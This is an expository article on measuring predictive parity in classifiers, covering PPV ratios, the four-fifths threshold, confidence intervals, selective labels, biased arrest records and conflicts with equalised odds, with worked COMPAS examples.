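In the fairness literature, reverse discrimination is a disparity that disadvantages the reference group. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) defines it for demographic parity by subtracting the protected group's rate of favourable predictions from the other group's rate. A positive result means the protected group is worse off, and a negative result means reverse discrimination.

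The sign is enough there because fewer favourable predictions are always the worse outcome. For predictive parity, the meaning of the sign also depends on whether the label is favourable. On the usual reading, reverse discrimination appears as R below 1 for a favourable label, as in Joshi's use of the term, and as R above 1 for an unfavourable label such as "high risk".

In US employment law, "reverse discrimination" is an informal name for a discrimination claim brought by a member of a majority group. In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that federal employment discrimination law does not require these claimants to meet a higher standard of evidence than others.

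### Four summaries, and a test to avoid

Published audits rarely stop at R. Four forms are in use:

- The directed ratio is R itself.
- The symmetric ratio is min(R, 1/R), which divides the smaller PPV by the larger and so never exceeds 1.
- The two-sided band passes a classifier if e < R < 1/e. With the usual e = 0.8, R must lie between 0.8 and 1.25. The *fairmodels* package applies this band to predictive parity and four other metrics, and the audit toolkit Aequitas also uses it.
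- The lowest-over-highest ratio divides the smallest PPV among any number of groups by the largest. With two groups it equals the symmetric ratio.

Some audits instead use a one-sided test, which passes any classifier with R above 0.8. The next table applies all five to two invented classifiers whose label is "high risk". In case A, the PPV is 0.80 for the reference group and 0.56 for the compared group. Case B swaps the two values, so the reference group's flags are less reliable.

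| Form | Case A | Case B | Detects the disparity against the reference group? | Keeps its direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directed ratio R | 0.70 | 1.43 | Yes | Yes |
| Symmetric ratio | 0.70 | 0.70 | Yes | No |
| Band from 0.8 to 1.25 | Fail | Fail | Yes | Only if the report also prints R |
| Lowest over highest | 0.70 | 0.70 | Yes | Only if the report names the two groups |
| One-sided test, R > 0.8 | Fail | Pass | No | No |

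The band and the symmetric ratio always give the same result, because R lies between 0.8 and 1.25 exactly when min(R, 1/R) is above 0.8. Swapping the reference group doesn't affect that result, but it can change the result of the one-sided test. For example, the COMPAS ratio between the sexes is 0.78 with men as the reference group, which fails the one-sided test, and 1.29 with women as the reference group, which passes.

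The one-sided test is even worse for a favourable label. It was designed for comparing selection rates, where only a low ratio is bad for the compared group. Suppose that 84 per cent of a minority group's accepted borrowers repay, against 60 per cent of the majority's. R is 1.40, which is usually read as a sign that the lender held the minority to a much stricter standard, yet the classifier passes because the test flags only low ratios. An auditor who used the test to protect the compared group would catch only the disparities that seem to favour it.

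One-tailed significance tests also miss gaps in the direction they don't test. Joshi tested only whether PPV was higher for Black people than for white people. It was lower in all four models, so each p-value was 1, and readers know about the gap only because Joshi also reported its sign and size. An absolute difference doesn't show which group has the higher PPV. *Evaluation of group fairness measures in student performance prediction problems* (2022) measures predictive parity as |PPV₁ − PPV₂|. In its example, predictions of a pass are right for 32 of 36 students in one group and 38 of 43 in the other, which gives 0.0052 whichever group comes first.

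Anyone who copies these formulas into code should check them first, because two published versions contain errors. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) describes a one-sided rule requiring a ratio of selection rates of at least p/100, but its formula reverses the inequality, so code written from it would pass the classifiers that ought to fail. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives the upper end of the band as 1/(1 − τ), where τ is the lower end. The limit that matches the paper's symmetric ratio is 1/τ. With τ = 0.8, the printed formula gives 5 instead of 1.25.

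With three or more groups, comparing each one with the reference group can leave the largest gap unmeasured. Suppose the reference group has a PPV of 0.70 and two other groups have 0.58 and 0.85. Their ratios to the reference group are 0.83 and 1.21, both within the band, but the ratio of 0.58 to 0.85 is 0.68. The lowest-over-highest form measures this gap, but the extreme values often come from the smallest groups, where chance has the most influence.

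### Ratio or difference

An auditor can also subtract one PPV from the other. In *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024) asked five teams why they had chosen the difference or the ratio. All five had used the difference because earlier papers did.

The two measures are closely related. Let d be the absolute difference between two groups' values of some metric, and let r be 1 minus the symmetric ratio, so that 0 means equality in both. Then

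r = d / (the larger of the two values)

The larger value is at most 1, so r is never smaller than d. A classifier within a tolerance of 0.1 on r is also within 0.1 on d, but the reverse does not hold. For example, false positive rates of 0.02 and 0.01 differ by only one percentage point, although people in one group are twice as likely to suffer that error.

To see how much this matters in practice, Yeh and colleagues generated 1.5 million logistic regressions (simple statistical classifiers) with random parameters for each of their settings. They used the COMPAS data, comparing Black and white defendants, and LIAR, a collection of political statements labelled true or false, comparing Democratic and Republican speakers. For each model they computed d and r for the false positive rate, the false negative rate and accuracy.

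For accuracy, which stayed between about 0.3 and 0.7, the difference d and the ratio r rose together almost in a straight line. The two error rates ranged from 0 to 1, and the same difference could occur with widely different ratios. When the researchers removed race or party from the inputs, along with features that stood in for them, the differences in error rates shrank without any effort to make the models fair, but the ratios still covered the whole scale. A model can therefore meet a limit on the difference by default.

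Yeh and colleagues then trained models to be both accurate and fair. When they added a penalty for unfairness, using the difference or the ratio gave nearly the same results. The choice mattered more with an algorithm that guarantees a fairness limit with high confidence. On COMPAS, models held to a small difference in false negative rates had widely varying ratios, while in models held to a ratio, the two measures changed together. They recommend the ratio unless there is an application-specific reason to prefer the difference.

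They did not test PPV, and their theorem suggests that the choice between the difference and the ratio often matters less there. If both PPVs lie between a and b and differ by d, then r, which is 1 minus the symmetric ratio, lies between d/b and d/(a + d). For PPVs between 0.5 and 0.8, a difference of 0.05 puts the symmetric ratio between 0.91 and 0.94, so the two measures support much the same conclusion. The choice matters more in screening for a rare disease. If 4 per cent of one group's positive results are correct and 2 per cent of another's, the difference is only 2 percentage points, but the second group has twice as many people recalled for every case found.

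A ratio of PPVs has a weakness that the difference lacks: it depends on whether the auditor counts the correct predictions or the wrong ones. *The Fairness Field Guide* notes that equal PPVs imply equal false discovery rates (1 minus PPV). That holds for exact equality. It does not hold for ratios:

| | Reference group | Compared group | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
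| False discovery rate | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.05 | 2.00 |

The same predictions look almost equal by the ratio of PPVs and twice as bad for the compared group by the ratio of false discovery rates. If the label is "high risk", the second row is hard to dismiss because it counts the people whom the flag misjudged. Yeh and colleagues' argument for ratios was strongest for values near zero, which here means the false discovery rate when PPVs are high and the PPV when they are low. An odds ratio avoids the choice, since starting from the wrong labels only gives its reciprocal. The odds of a correct label are 19 to 1 in the reference group and 9 to 1 in the compared group, a ratio of 0.47, and the reciprocal is 2.11. However, few readers of audits think in odds, and printing both PPVs beside R largely serves the same purpose.

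Because the compared group's PPV cannot exceed 1, R cannot exceed 1 divided by the reference group's PPV. If the reference group's PPV is 0.95, R can be at most 1.05. If it is above 0.80, R cannot reach 1.25, the upper end of the usual band. Suppose a "high risk" label is right for 82 per cent of the reference group's flagged members and 99 per cent of the compared group's. R is then 1.21, which passes, although the reference group's flags are wrong 18 times as often.

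The lower bound is also lenient. If the reference group's PPV is 0.95, the other group's PPV can fall almost to 0.76 before the classifier fails the criterion. At that point, nearly 24% of the other group's positive predictions are wrong, compared with 5% of the reference group's.

### Where the 0.8 threshold comes from

The threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in the 1978 US federal guidelines on hiring and other employment decisions. Enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate (the share of its applicants who are selected) as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The rule has no upper limit of 1.25, and it does not depend on whether the people selected later succeed.

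Watkins and colleagues object to how computer scientists adopted the four-fifths rule. They trace how a rule of thumb for certain agencies became a definition of discrimination, spread from employment to any decision, and in one influential version came to compare groups with the majority instead of the group with the highest rate. Even in employment law, they argue, failing the rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact. Courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance, and an employer can still defend a practice that produces a disparity by showing that the business needs it.

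They think applying the threshold to other metrics departs even further from the law. Their example is Aequitas, whose documentation at the time counted any disparity between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, including disparities in false positive rates, and cited the four-fifths rule as the reason. Of the seven toolkits they surveyed in February 2022, six suggested an 80 per cent threshold for selection rates, and Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested none. One data scientist who found no threshold in Fairlearn applied the 0.8 from IBM's AI Fairness 360 instead.

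The toolmakers defend the four-fifths threshold mostly on practical grounds. Wiśniewski and Biecek say that hardly any classifier could match groups exactly, so a test needs some margin. They acknowledge that the rule was written for selection rates and carries caveats about sample size, but they consider it a good guideline and made it the default for all five of their metrics. Users can change the value, and Wiśniewski and Biecek advise them to consider whether their case needs a different one. (The package's printed verdict "passes 4/5 metrics" gives the number of metrics passed and doesn't refer to the four-fifths threshold.) Watkins and colleagues quote a more cautious paper on H2O.ai's machine learning tools, which admits that the threshold may not be relevant to measures other than the ratio of selection rates.

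Auditors need a margin, as the toolmakers say, but that does not justify using 0.8 for PPV. A lower selection rate clearly disadvantages the group that has it, while a lower PPV can indicate a disadvantage to either group. Selection rates are also often low, so a small difference can push their ratio below 0.8, whereas high PPVs have to differ widely before their ratio leaves the band. The COMPAS ratios of predictive values by race, 1.06 and 0.91, are well within the band, but the ratio of false positive rates, 1.91, is far outside it. An auditor who applied the band to both metrics would agree with Northpointe on predictive values and with ProPublica on false positive rates, with only a hiring guideline to justify the cut-off.

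*Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (November 2026) accepts ratios between 0.80 and 1.25 for both selection rates and true positive rates, citing the four-fifths rule for both. Goodman-Meza and colleagues apply the same band to predictive values. They divide each group's value by the highest one, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 and the upper limit never applies. All their PPV ratios fall within the band. The lowest, 0.969 for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients, reflects one wrong label among 32, compared with none among 91 for non-Indigenous patients. The result is reassuring because there are so few errors, and passing the threshold adds no further reassurance.

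European law does not set a numerical threshold either. Grazioso and colleagues note that neither the EU's data protection regulation nor its AI Act specifies how to measure bias. Under EU law, a statistical disparity is not in itself discrimination, though it can be enough to shift the burden of proof to the organisation that made the decisions. An auditor who needs a tolerance for PPV therefore has to justify it by the consequences of a wrong label, for instance by deciding how many extra wrongly flagged people per hundred would be too many.

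### Ratios across several classes

A classifier with K labels has K ratios for each pair of groups, and averaging them can hide disparities. In the earlier three-class example, the ratios were 0.75, 1.00 and 1.33, and their average, 1.03, looks like parity. Using the worst symmetric ratio, 0.75, avoids this problem, provided the report also names the label and groups it came from.

Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov (2025) argue in *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* that ratios and differences can discount disparities in rare labels, lack a fixed scale, and fail to distinguish classifiers with different degrees of bias. For example, a worst-case ratio gives the same score to a classifier with one unreliable label and a classifier with ten equally unreliable ones.

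An earlier version of the work, *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification* (Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov, 2022), explains the first two. If a label is very rare, every reasonable classifier assigns it to very few people, so the differences between groups' rates are close to zero even when the errors are very unequal. A ratio would reveal the imbalance, but it grows without limit as the smaller rate approaches zero.

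Their alternative is the share of the population that a classifier treats differently from a common baseline, with the baseline chosen to make that share as small as possible. They tried it on a model that predicted the type of delivery from US birth records for 2017. When births were grouped by the mother's race, the share was between 0.65 and 1.12 per cent. A reader can understand this share without knowing how many classes or groups there were.

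The measure tests equalised odds, so it cannot replace a PPV ratio, and the objections apply only partly to it. A label's rarity does not by itself make its PPV small, because the denominator is the number of people who received the label. If a rare diagnosis is correct for 90 per cent of the people who receive it in one group and 60 per cent in another, the PPVs differ by 30 points however few people receive it. The symmetric ratio also stays between 0 and 1, so the objection that a ratio has no upper limit does not apply to it.

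The ratio does not show how many people a disparity affects. R can be 0.8 whether ten people received the label or ten thousand did. Multiplying the gap in PPV by the number of labelled people in the group for which the label is less reliable gives the number of extra wrong labels. In the COMPAS data, about 33 fewer of the 854 white defendants labelled higher-risk would have been wrongly labelled if that label had been as reliable for them as for Black defendants. About 93 fewer of the 1,522 Black defendants labelled low-risk would have been wrongly labelled if that label had been as reliable for them as for white defendants.

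## Estimating the ratio from limited and incomplete data

A PPV calculated from 20 people is a rough estimate, and dividing it by another rough estimate adds more error. In the earlier three-class example, the class 1 label was correct for 12 of the 20 people who received it in group B and 32 of the 40 in group A, a ratio of 0.75. An auditor needs to know how far chance alone could have moved this ratio before calling it a disparity.

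### An interval for the ratio

The usual interval is calculated on the logarithm of the ratio, because halving and doubling are then equally far from parity. If x is the number of correct predictions of a label and n the number of people who received it, the standard error of log R is

SE = √(1/x_B − 1/n_B + 1/x_A − 1/n_A)

This is a special case of a formula in the paper *Applying the compound Poisson process model to the reporting of injury-related mortality*. The general formula adds the relative variances of the two rates and subtracts a term for their covariance. Here the covariance is zero because the groups contain different people, and the relative variance of a share x/n is 1/x − 1/n.

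For class 1, the calculation goes as follows:

1. SE = √(1/12 − 1/20 + 1/32 − 1/40) = √0.0396 = 0.199.
2. The logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288, and 1.96 × 0.199 = 0.390.
3. The 95 per cent interval on the log scale runs from −0.678 to 0.102.
4. Taking exponentials gives an interval for R from 0.51 to 1.11.

The data are therefore compatible with both parity and a label that is right only half as often in group B. More data would narrow the interval, as the second row of this table shows.

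| Comparison | R | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1: 12 of 20 against 32 of 40 | 0.75 | 0.51 to 1.11 |
| The same shares with ten times as many people | 0.75 | 0.66 to 0.85 |
| COMPAS, higher-risk label, Black against white defendants | 1.06 | 1.00 to 1.14 |
| COMPAS, low-risk label, Black against white defendants | 0.91 | 0.87 to 0.96 |

Even with 600 predictions, the interval in the second row contains 0.8, so an auditor could be confident of a disparity but not of a failure under the usual band. The COMPAS intervals lie wholly inside that band. The interval for the higher-risk label starts at 0.998, just below 1, so the PPV gap is borderline. A slightly different test or selection of defendants could make the gap significant, which may be why *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* found that it was. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gap in the low-risk label.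 However, these intervals account only for chance, not for the surplus reoffenders that Barenstein found in the file.

The formula is unreliable when counts are very small. If a label is right for all three people who received it, 1/x − 1/n is zero, which implies that three cases are enough to know the PPV exactly. Resampling the data (the bootstrap) has the same defect, since every resample of three correct predictions is also all correct. *Compbdt*, which describes a program for comparing diagnostic tests, cites a comparison of 73 intervals for a ratio of two proportions, in which the best was an approximate "score" interval that adds 0.5 to the observed counts.

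Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose using a standard large-sample test if every relevant count is at least 30, and a Bayesian estimate with a flat prior otherwise. For three correct predictions out of three, the Bayesian estimate gives a 95 per cent probability that the PPV is between 0.40 and 0.99. They tried the method on demographic parity and equal TPR, but their theorem covers any smooth function of the counts, including a ratio of PPVs.

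They also want the significance test to replace the fixed tolerance, because the tolerance is the same for a group of 10 as for a group of 10,000. Dropping the tolerance goes too far for an audit, because the test alone flags trivial gaps in very large groups and misses serious ones in very small groups. Comparing the whole interval with a justified tolerance avoids both mistakes.

### Labels that hardly anyone receives

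The ratio is undefined if one group receives no positive predictions, because that group then has no PPV. It is also undefined if both PPVs exist but the one in the denominator is zero, as *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) notes of a similar measure. Software that replaces an undefined PPV with 0 will report the worst possible disparity, while software that skips the group will report no disparity, so an audit should print the counts and mark such cases as undefined.

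Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, studied how often this happens and how six fairness measures behave as classes and groups become unequal in size. They generated all 553,270,671 possible tables of results for 56 people in two groups and two classes, and calculated each measure as a difference between the groups. They checked the measures against seven properties of stability and symmetry. Demographic parity satisfied five, equal TPR satisfied three, and equal PPV and equal NPV satisfied none.

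Three of the findings matter for predictive parity:

- When one group was very small, undefined values were the most common result.
- When the groups differed in size, the distribution of PPV gaps was lopsided, so that chance favoured one group.
- When one class was very rare, exact parity became much more likely.

The last finding arises because almost any positive prediction is correct in both groups if nearly everyone belongs to the positive class, while both PPVs are often zero if hardly anyone does. When both are zero, their difference is zero, which counts as perfect parity, but their ratio is undefined.

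Brzezinski and colleagues also trained six kinds of classifier on samples of 1,100 people from the Adult census data, with women as the protected group, and varied the share of high earners from 1 to 99 per cent. Over 50 random splits, the gaps in PPV and NPV were the least stable of the six measures. The instability came from small counts. With 2 per cent high earners, each test set held about seven, and the random forest found on average 2.2 per cent of them. It therefore found none in at least four runs out of five, and in those runs its PPV was either zero or undefined.

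They conclude that predictive parity mainly suits data with fairly balanced classes and groups. That advice is sound for small samples, but the problem comes largely from having too few people with a positive prediction. If a disease affects 1 per cent of a million patients, there are still plenty of positive predictions to count. The study also treats all tables as equally likely, including those of classifiers that are usually wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that using only 56 people may exaggerate how often undefined values and exact parity occur, so its frequencies are not forecasts for a real audit.

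### The worst of many ratios

An auditor who calculates many ratios and reports the worst will find disparities even where none exist. Suppose a label has a true PPV of 0.70 in every group, and 40 people in each group receive it. With two groups, the lowest observed PPV divided by the highest will typically be about 0.89. With ten groups, it will be about 0.73, which fails the usual threshold. The same effect inflated the fold-by-fold maximum that Grazioso and colleagues used.

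Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that all the common summaries of disparity across groups, including the gap and ratio between the highest and lowest values, can overstate the true disparity. When they divided 5,000 simulated people into between 5 and 150 groups, every summary did so, and the error grew as the groups became smaller. A model can therefore look less fair by language than by age only because there are more languages than age bands.

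Their remedy uses the variance of the groups' values, because the part due to chance is easy to estimate and subtract:

corrected variance = observed variance − average of p(1 − p)/n

In the ten-group example, the observed variance would average about 0.00525. Subtracting the variance expected from chance, 0.7 × 0.3 / 40 = 0.00525, leaves zero. A bootstrap interval needs a second correction because resampling adds more noise. In simulations with 100 equally sized groups and no true disparity, the ordinary 95 per cent bootstrap interval never contained the true variance, while the doubly corrected interval contained it in 99.7 per cent of runs. On the Adult data, the correction removed the apparent evidence that TPR differed by race or age. The corrected variance shows whether groups differ, but an auditor still needs the separate ratios to find which label and group are responsible.

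Confidence intervals need to be wider when many ratios are tested at once. Three classes and four groups give 18 pairwise ratios, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 per cent level would be 60 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which here raises the multiplier in the interval from 1.96 to 2.99.

### A significance test on 250 folds

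In a November 2025 recidivism study, Joshi tried to separate real fairness violations from chance and found a significant violation of predictive parity against white people, or "reverse discrimination". Joshi gives the dataset's size as 250,000, but *NIJ's Recidivism Challenge Full Dataset*, from the National Institute of Justice, covers roughly 26,000 people paroled in Georgia. The American Statistical Association's *NIJ Recidivism Challenge Dataset* gives the exact number as 25,835, and the counts in Joshi's tables add up to 25,750.

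Joshi used cross-validation with 250 folds, or 103 people per fold. For each of four models, Joshi used a two-sample t-test to compare the average PPVs for white and Black people. The last column below is a check based on the number of people who received each prediction, which the paper gives for another test. It assumes PPVs of about 70 per cent, in line with the models' accuracy of 66 to 74 per cent.

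| Model | PPV for white people minus PPV for Black people | Published t | Gap divided by its standard error, from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 5.0 points | 44.06 | 4.5 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 2.8 points | 31.86 | 2.9 |
| Random forest | 1.2 points | 14.33 | 1.2 |
| Gradient boosting | 1.2 points | 14.12 | 1.3 |

A gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The first two gaps meet this threshold, but the last two, which belong to the most accurate models, do not.

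Joshi reports the same gaps for both labels, and it is unclear from the formulas which label the gaps describe. The paper codes "no recidivism" as 0. Its formula for predictive parity, P(y = 0 | ŷ = 0), is the PPV of that label, but the sentence introducing the formula refers to people predicted to be in the negative class. The paper later uses the same formula for NPV and reports different gaps, from −0.4 to 1.8 points, so at least one set of figures has the wrong formula. If the gaps in the table belong to "will reoffend", the two smaller ones still reach only about 1.7 standard errors.

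The published t-values are too large partly because a t-test assumes independent observations, but any two folds share most of their training data. The Nadeau–Bengio correction accounts for this overlap by replacing 1/R in the variance of the average, where R is the number of results, with 1/R + (test size / training size). In an example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), with 50 results and test sets a ninth the size of the training sets, the correction lowers t from 4.42 to 1.73 and raises the p-value from 0.000055 to 0.091.

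With 250 folds, each test set is tiny compared with its training set, so the correction divides t by only about 1.4, which would still leave gradient boosting with a t of 10. The larger problem is that the published values don't fit folds of 103 people. Such a fold has about 18 white people whom the model predicts will not reoffend, and a PPV based on 18 people varies by about 11 percentage points from fold to fold. Averaged over 250 folds, this variation gives a t of about 1.3, the same as the check from the counts. A t of 14 would require PPVs that vary by only about 1 point, as if each were based on more than 2,000 labelled people per group. Joshi's 250 values may therefore have come from much larger, overlapping sets of people.

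Confidence intervals built from cross-validation folds are generally unreliable. In one example from Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani's *Cross-validation* (2021), intervals meant to miss the true error 10 per cent of the time missed it 31 per cent of the time. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) tested the usual five-fold interval on more than 1,800 datasets and found that nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 55 per cent of the time. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020) offers intervals that become exact in large samples, and notes that the popular cross-validated t-test is not guaranteed to be correct.

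Bates and colleagues add that cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on similar samples better than it estimates the error of the particular model in use. An auditor usually cares about the latter. Testing that model once, on people it was not trained on, requires no folds and allows the auditor to use the simple interval above.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A lender learns whether applicants repay only if it grants them loans, which researchers call the selective labels problem. The lender can still compute the PPV of "grant the loan", because everyone in the denominator received a loan. It cannot compute the NPV, which is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, or the TPR and FPR, because these all depend on the outcomes of refused applicants. A lender can therefore check predictive parity for approvals, but not overall predictive parity.

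The pattern reverses when outcomes are unobserved for people given the unfavourable label. If a court detains everyone labelled "high risk", nobody can observe whether they would have reoffended, so the NPV can be calculated but not the PPV.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that equality among accepted people does not guarantee equality among all applicants. Comparing TPR among accepted people is uninformative, because they were all accepted and the rate is therefore 100 per cent in both groups. They also warn that a lender could accept people with similar repayment rates from each group even though the groups as a whole differ. Predictive parity requires only equal repayment rates among accepted people, so the PPV is not wrong in this case, but the criterion does not account for differences among all applicants.

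Lenders often fill in the missing outcomes with predictions, a practice called reject inference, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes. This is risky for NPV because every outcome in the calculation is a guess. If the guesses overstate repayment by 5 points in one group and are right in the other, the gap in NPV is wrong by 5 points. Lending to a small random sample of applicants the model would refuse gives real outcomes but leads to some extra defaults.

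PPV loses its advantage when a new model replaces the old one, because the new model may approve people whose outcomes are unknown. Suppose the new model would approve 800 people in a group. The old model approved 600 of them, of whom 510 repaid, and the other 200 have no outcomes. The new model's PPV is 64 per cent if none of the 200 would have repaid and 89 per cent if all of them would have. Reporting this range for each group is more honest than assuming the 200 would have repaid at the same rate as the 600. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) applies the same idea to several fairness measures, including equal PPV and equal NPV, by letting the unseen outcomes take any value.

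### Outcomes recorded unequally

Some outcomes are recorded incorrectly. In the Georgia data, recidivism means an arrest for a new crime, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Putting the results into context*. Some people reoffend without being arrested, and the police may arrest a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in another.

Suppose a model flags 100 people in each of two groups. Suppose also that the police arrest 80 per cent of the reoffenders in group A and 60 per cent of those in group B, and never arrest anyone for a crime they did not commit.

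| | Group A | Group B | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: flagged people who reoffend | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| Case 1: flagged people with a new arrest | 48 | 36 | 0.75 |
| Case 2: flagged people who reoffend | 45 | 60 | 1.33 |
| Case 2: flagged people with a new arrest | 36 | 36 | 1.00 |

Unequal policing creates a gap in PPV in the first case and hides one in the second. Without wrongful arrests, the measured ratio is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the arrest rates among reoffenders, here 60/80 or 0.75. A larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

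A small difference in policing could account for the whole gap in PPV between Black and white defendants. Among those COMPAS labelled higher-risk, it would be enough for the police to have caught 85 per cent of Black reoffenders and 80 per cent of white ones. ProPublica's data cannot show whether this happened, because they contain no record of undetected crimes.

In *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database*, Verrey, Neyroud and colleagues (2025) used convictions instead of arrests to forecast reoffending in England and Wales. They argue that arrests reflect police bias, especially when they come from proactive policing, and that a conviction requires much stronger evidence. They accept that convictions miss undetected crimes and cases that never end in a guilty verdict, and that courts can be biased too. Using convictions removes many wrongful arrests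 from the count, but the PPV ratio will still be wrong if reoffenders in one group are more likely to be convicted than those in the other.

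## Why predictive parity conflicts with equalised odds and demographic parity

When base rates differ between two groups, the PPV ratio can be far from 1 even if the classifier has identical error rates in both groups, the sample is large and the records are accurate. The arithmetic shows why COMPAS could not have passed both Northpointe's test and ProPublica's exactly, and how close a classifier can come to passing both.

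### How the base rate enters the PPV

Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, so it satisfies equalised odds. The base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 0.8 × 500 = 400 | 0.8 × 200 = 160 |
| False positives | 0.2 × 500 = 100 | 0.2 × 800 = 160 |
| PPV | 400 / 500 = 0.80 | 160 / 320 = 0.50 |
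| NPV | 400 / 500 = 0.80 | 640 / 680 = 0.94 |

With group A as the reference, the PPV ratio is 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625. The classifier separates the two classes equally well in both groups, but group B has fewer people who can become true positives and more who can become false positives.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. In a group with base rate p, true positives make up p × TPR of the group and false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR, so

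PPV = p × TPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

The relationship is easier to see in odds. Dividing PPV by 1 − PPV cancels the long denominator:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = (TPR / FPR) × p / (1 − p)

The left side is the odds that a positive label is right. The right side is the likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds of belonging to the positive class before any prediction. In the example, the likelihood ratio is 4 in both groups. Group A starts at even odds and ends at 4 to 1, a PPV of 0.80. Group B starts at 1 to 4 and ends at even odds, a PPV of 0.50.

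The formula for NPV turns the base-rate odds upside down:

NPV / (1 − NPV) = [(1 − FPR) / (1 − TPR)] × (1 − p) / p

Under equalised odds, the group with the lower base rate therefore has the less reliable positive label and the more reliable negative one.

Solving the PPV equation for FPR gives the identity that Chouldechova used to explain the COMPAS dispute:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

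For group B to have a PPV of 0.80 at the same TPR, its FPR would have to be 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05, a quarter of group A's. The classifier would have to cut group B's false positives from 160 to 40 while keeping all 160 true positives. Raising the cut-off would normally lose some true positives, so the classifier would need better information about group B.

### Which rates can be equal together

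If two groups have the same TPR and FPR, they have the same likelihood ratio, and their PPV odds differ by the same factor as their base-rate odds. Provided that each group contains both classes and receives some positive predictions, equal PPVs are then possible in only three cases:

- The base rates are equal.
- The FPR is zero in both groups, so every positive label is right.
- The TPR is zero in both groups, so every positive label is wrong.

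*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual exceptions, which are equal base rates or a perfect predictor. For PPV alone, the predictor does not have to be perfect. A classifier that finds only 30 per cent of the actual positives but never mislabels a negative has a PPV of 1 in every group.

Overall predictive parity is stricter because it also requires equal NPVs. When base rates differ, a classifier can satisfy both it and equalised odds only if it is always right or always wrong. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves the corresponding result for scores, which can satisfy both separation and sufficiency only if they determine the outcome with certainty.

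Groups with equal PPVs can also have equal TPRs or equal FPRs, taken separately. At a PPV of 0.80, groups A and B can both have a TPR of 0.8 if their FPRs are 0.20 and 0.05. They can both have an FPR of 0.05 if their TPRs are 0.2 and 0.8. When the FPRs match, the TPR of group A, which has the higher base rate, must be a quarter of group B's, so it can never exceed 0.25.

Defrance and De Bie (2023) worked out which combinations of seven two-class measures can be satisfied together. They count a combination as possible only if it allows a range of rates across a range of unequal base rates, which excludes special cases such as an FPR of exactly zero. All 21 pairs are possible, but only five of the 35 sets of three are, and no set of four is.

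Equal PPV appears in two of the five. One adds equal TPR and an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives, but that ratio follows automatically from the other two conditions. The other adds equal NPV and equal accuracy. Defrance and De Bie solved this case numerically, though a short argument also settles it. Accuracy is an average of PPV and NPV, weighted by how often the classifier gives each label. Groups with unequal base rates but equal predictive values must receive the labels at different rates, so their accuracies match only if PPV and NPV are the same number. (The paper calls equal NPV "predictive equality", a name that Grazioso and colleagues use for equal FPR.)

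### What the conflict meant for COMPAS defendants

Chouldechova analysed 6,150 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data and set out three ways to resolve the conflict, each giving up one of the three equalities. The table shows the results of each, calculated from ProPublica's counts by changing only the Black defendants' rates.

| Rates made equal | Rate that still differs | Black defendants | White defendants |
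|---|---|---|---|
| PPV and FPR | TPR | 32.0% | 52.3% |
| PPV and TPR | FPR | 38.3% | 23.5% |
| TPR and FPR | PPV | 70.2% | 59.1% |

The first option would raise the share of Black reoffenders that COMPAS misses from 28 to 68 per cent, which Chouldechova calls a substantial drop in accuracy. She thinks the first two options may generally be undesirable, because they can reduce the disparity among people who do not reoffend while increasing it among those who do, or the reverse. In some cases she would prefer the third option, which gives up predictive parity. For COMPAS, it would produce a PPV ratio of 1.19, still inside the usual band.

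Her reason is what unequal error rates do to defendants. She imagines a court that gives everyone with a low-risk label a penalty t_min and everyone with a high-risk label a harsher penalty t_max. The average penalty in any group then depends only on how many of its members receive the high-risk label. Subtracting the white average from the Black average gives

- among people who do not reoffend: (t_max − t_min) × (FPR of Black defendants − FPR of white defendants)
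- among people who reoffend: (t_max − t_min) × (FNR of white defendants − FNR of Black defendants)

FNR is the false negative rate, 1 − TPR. If the two penalties differed by 12 months, then under the COMPAS error rates Black defendants who did not reoffend would get an extra 2.6 months on average, and those who did reoffend would get an extra 2.4.

Chouldechova also applied this rule to the Florida data, using sentence ranges from Pennsylvania's guidelines, and tried a second rule under which the sentence rises steadily with the score. Under both rules, Black defendants received longer sentences on average than white defendants with the same outcome, except in the most serious category of charge, where the samples were small.

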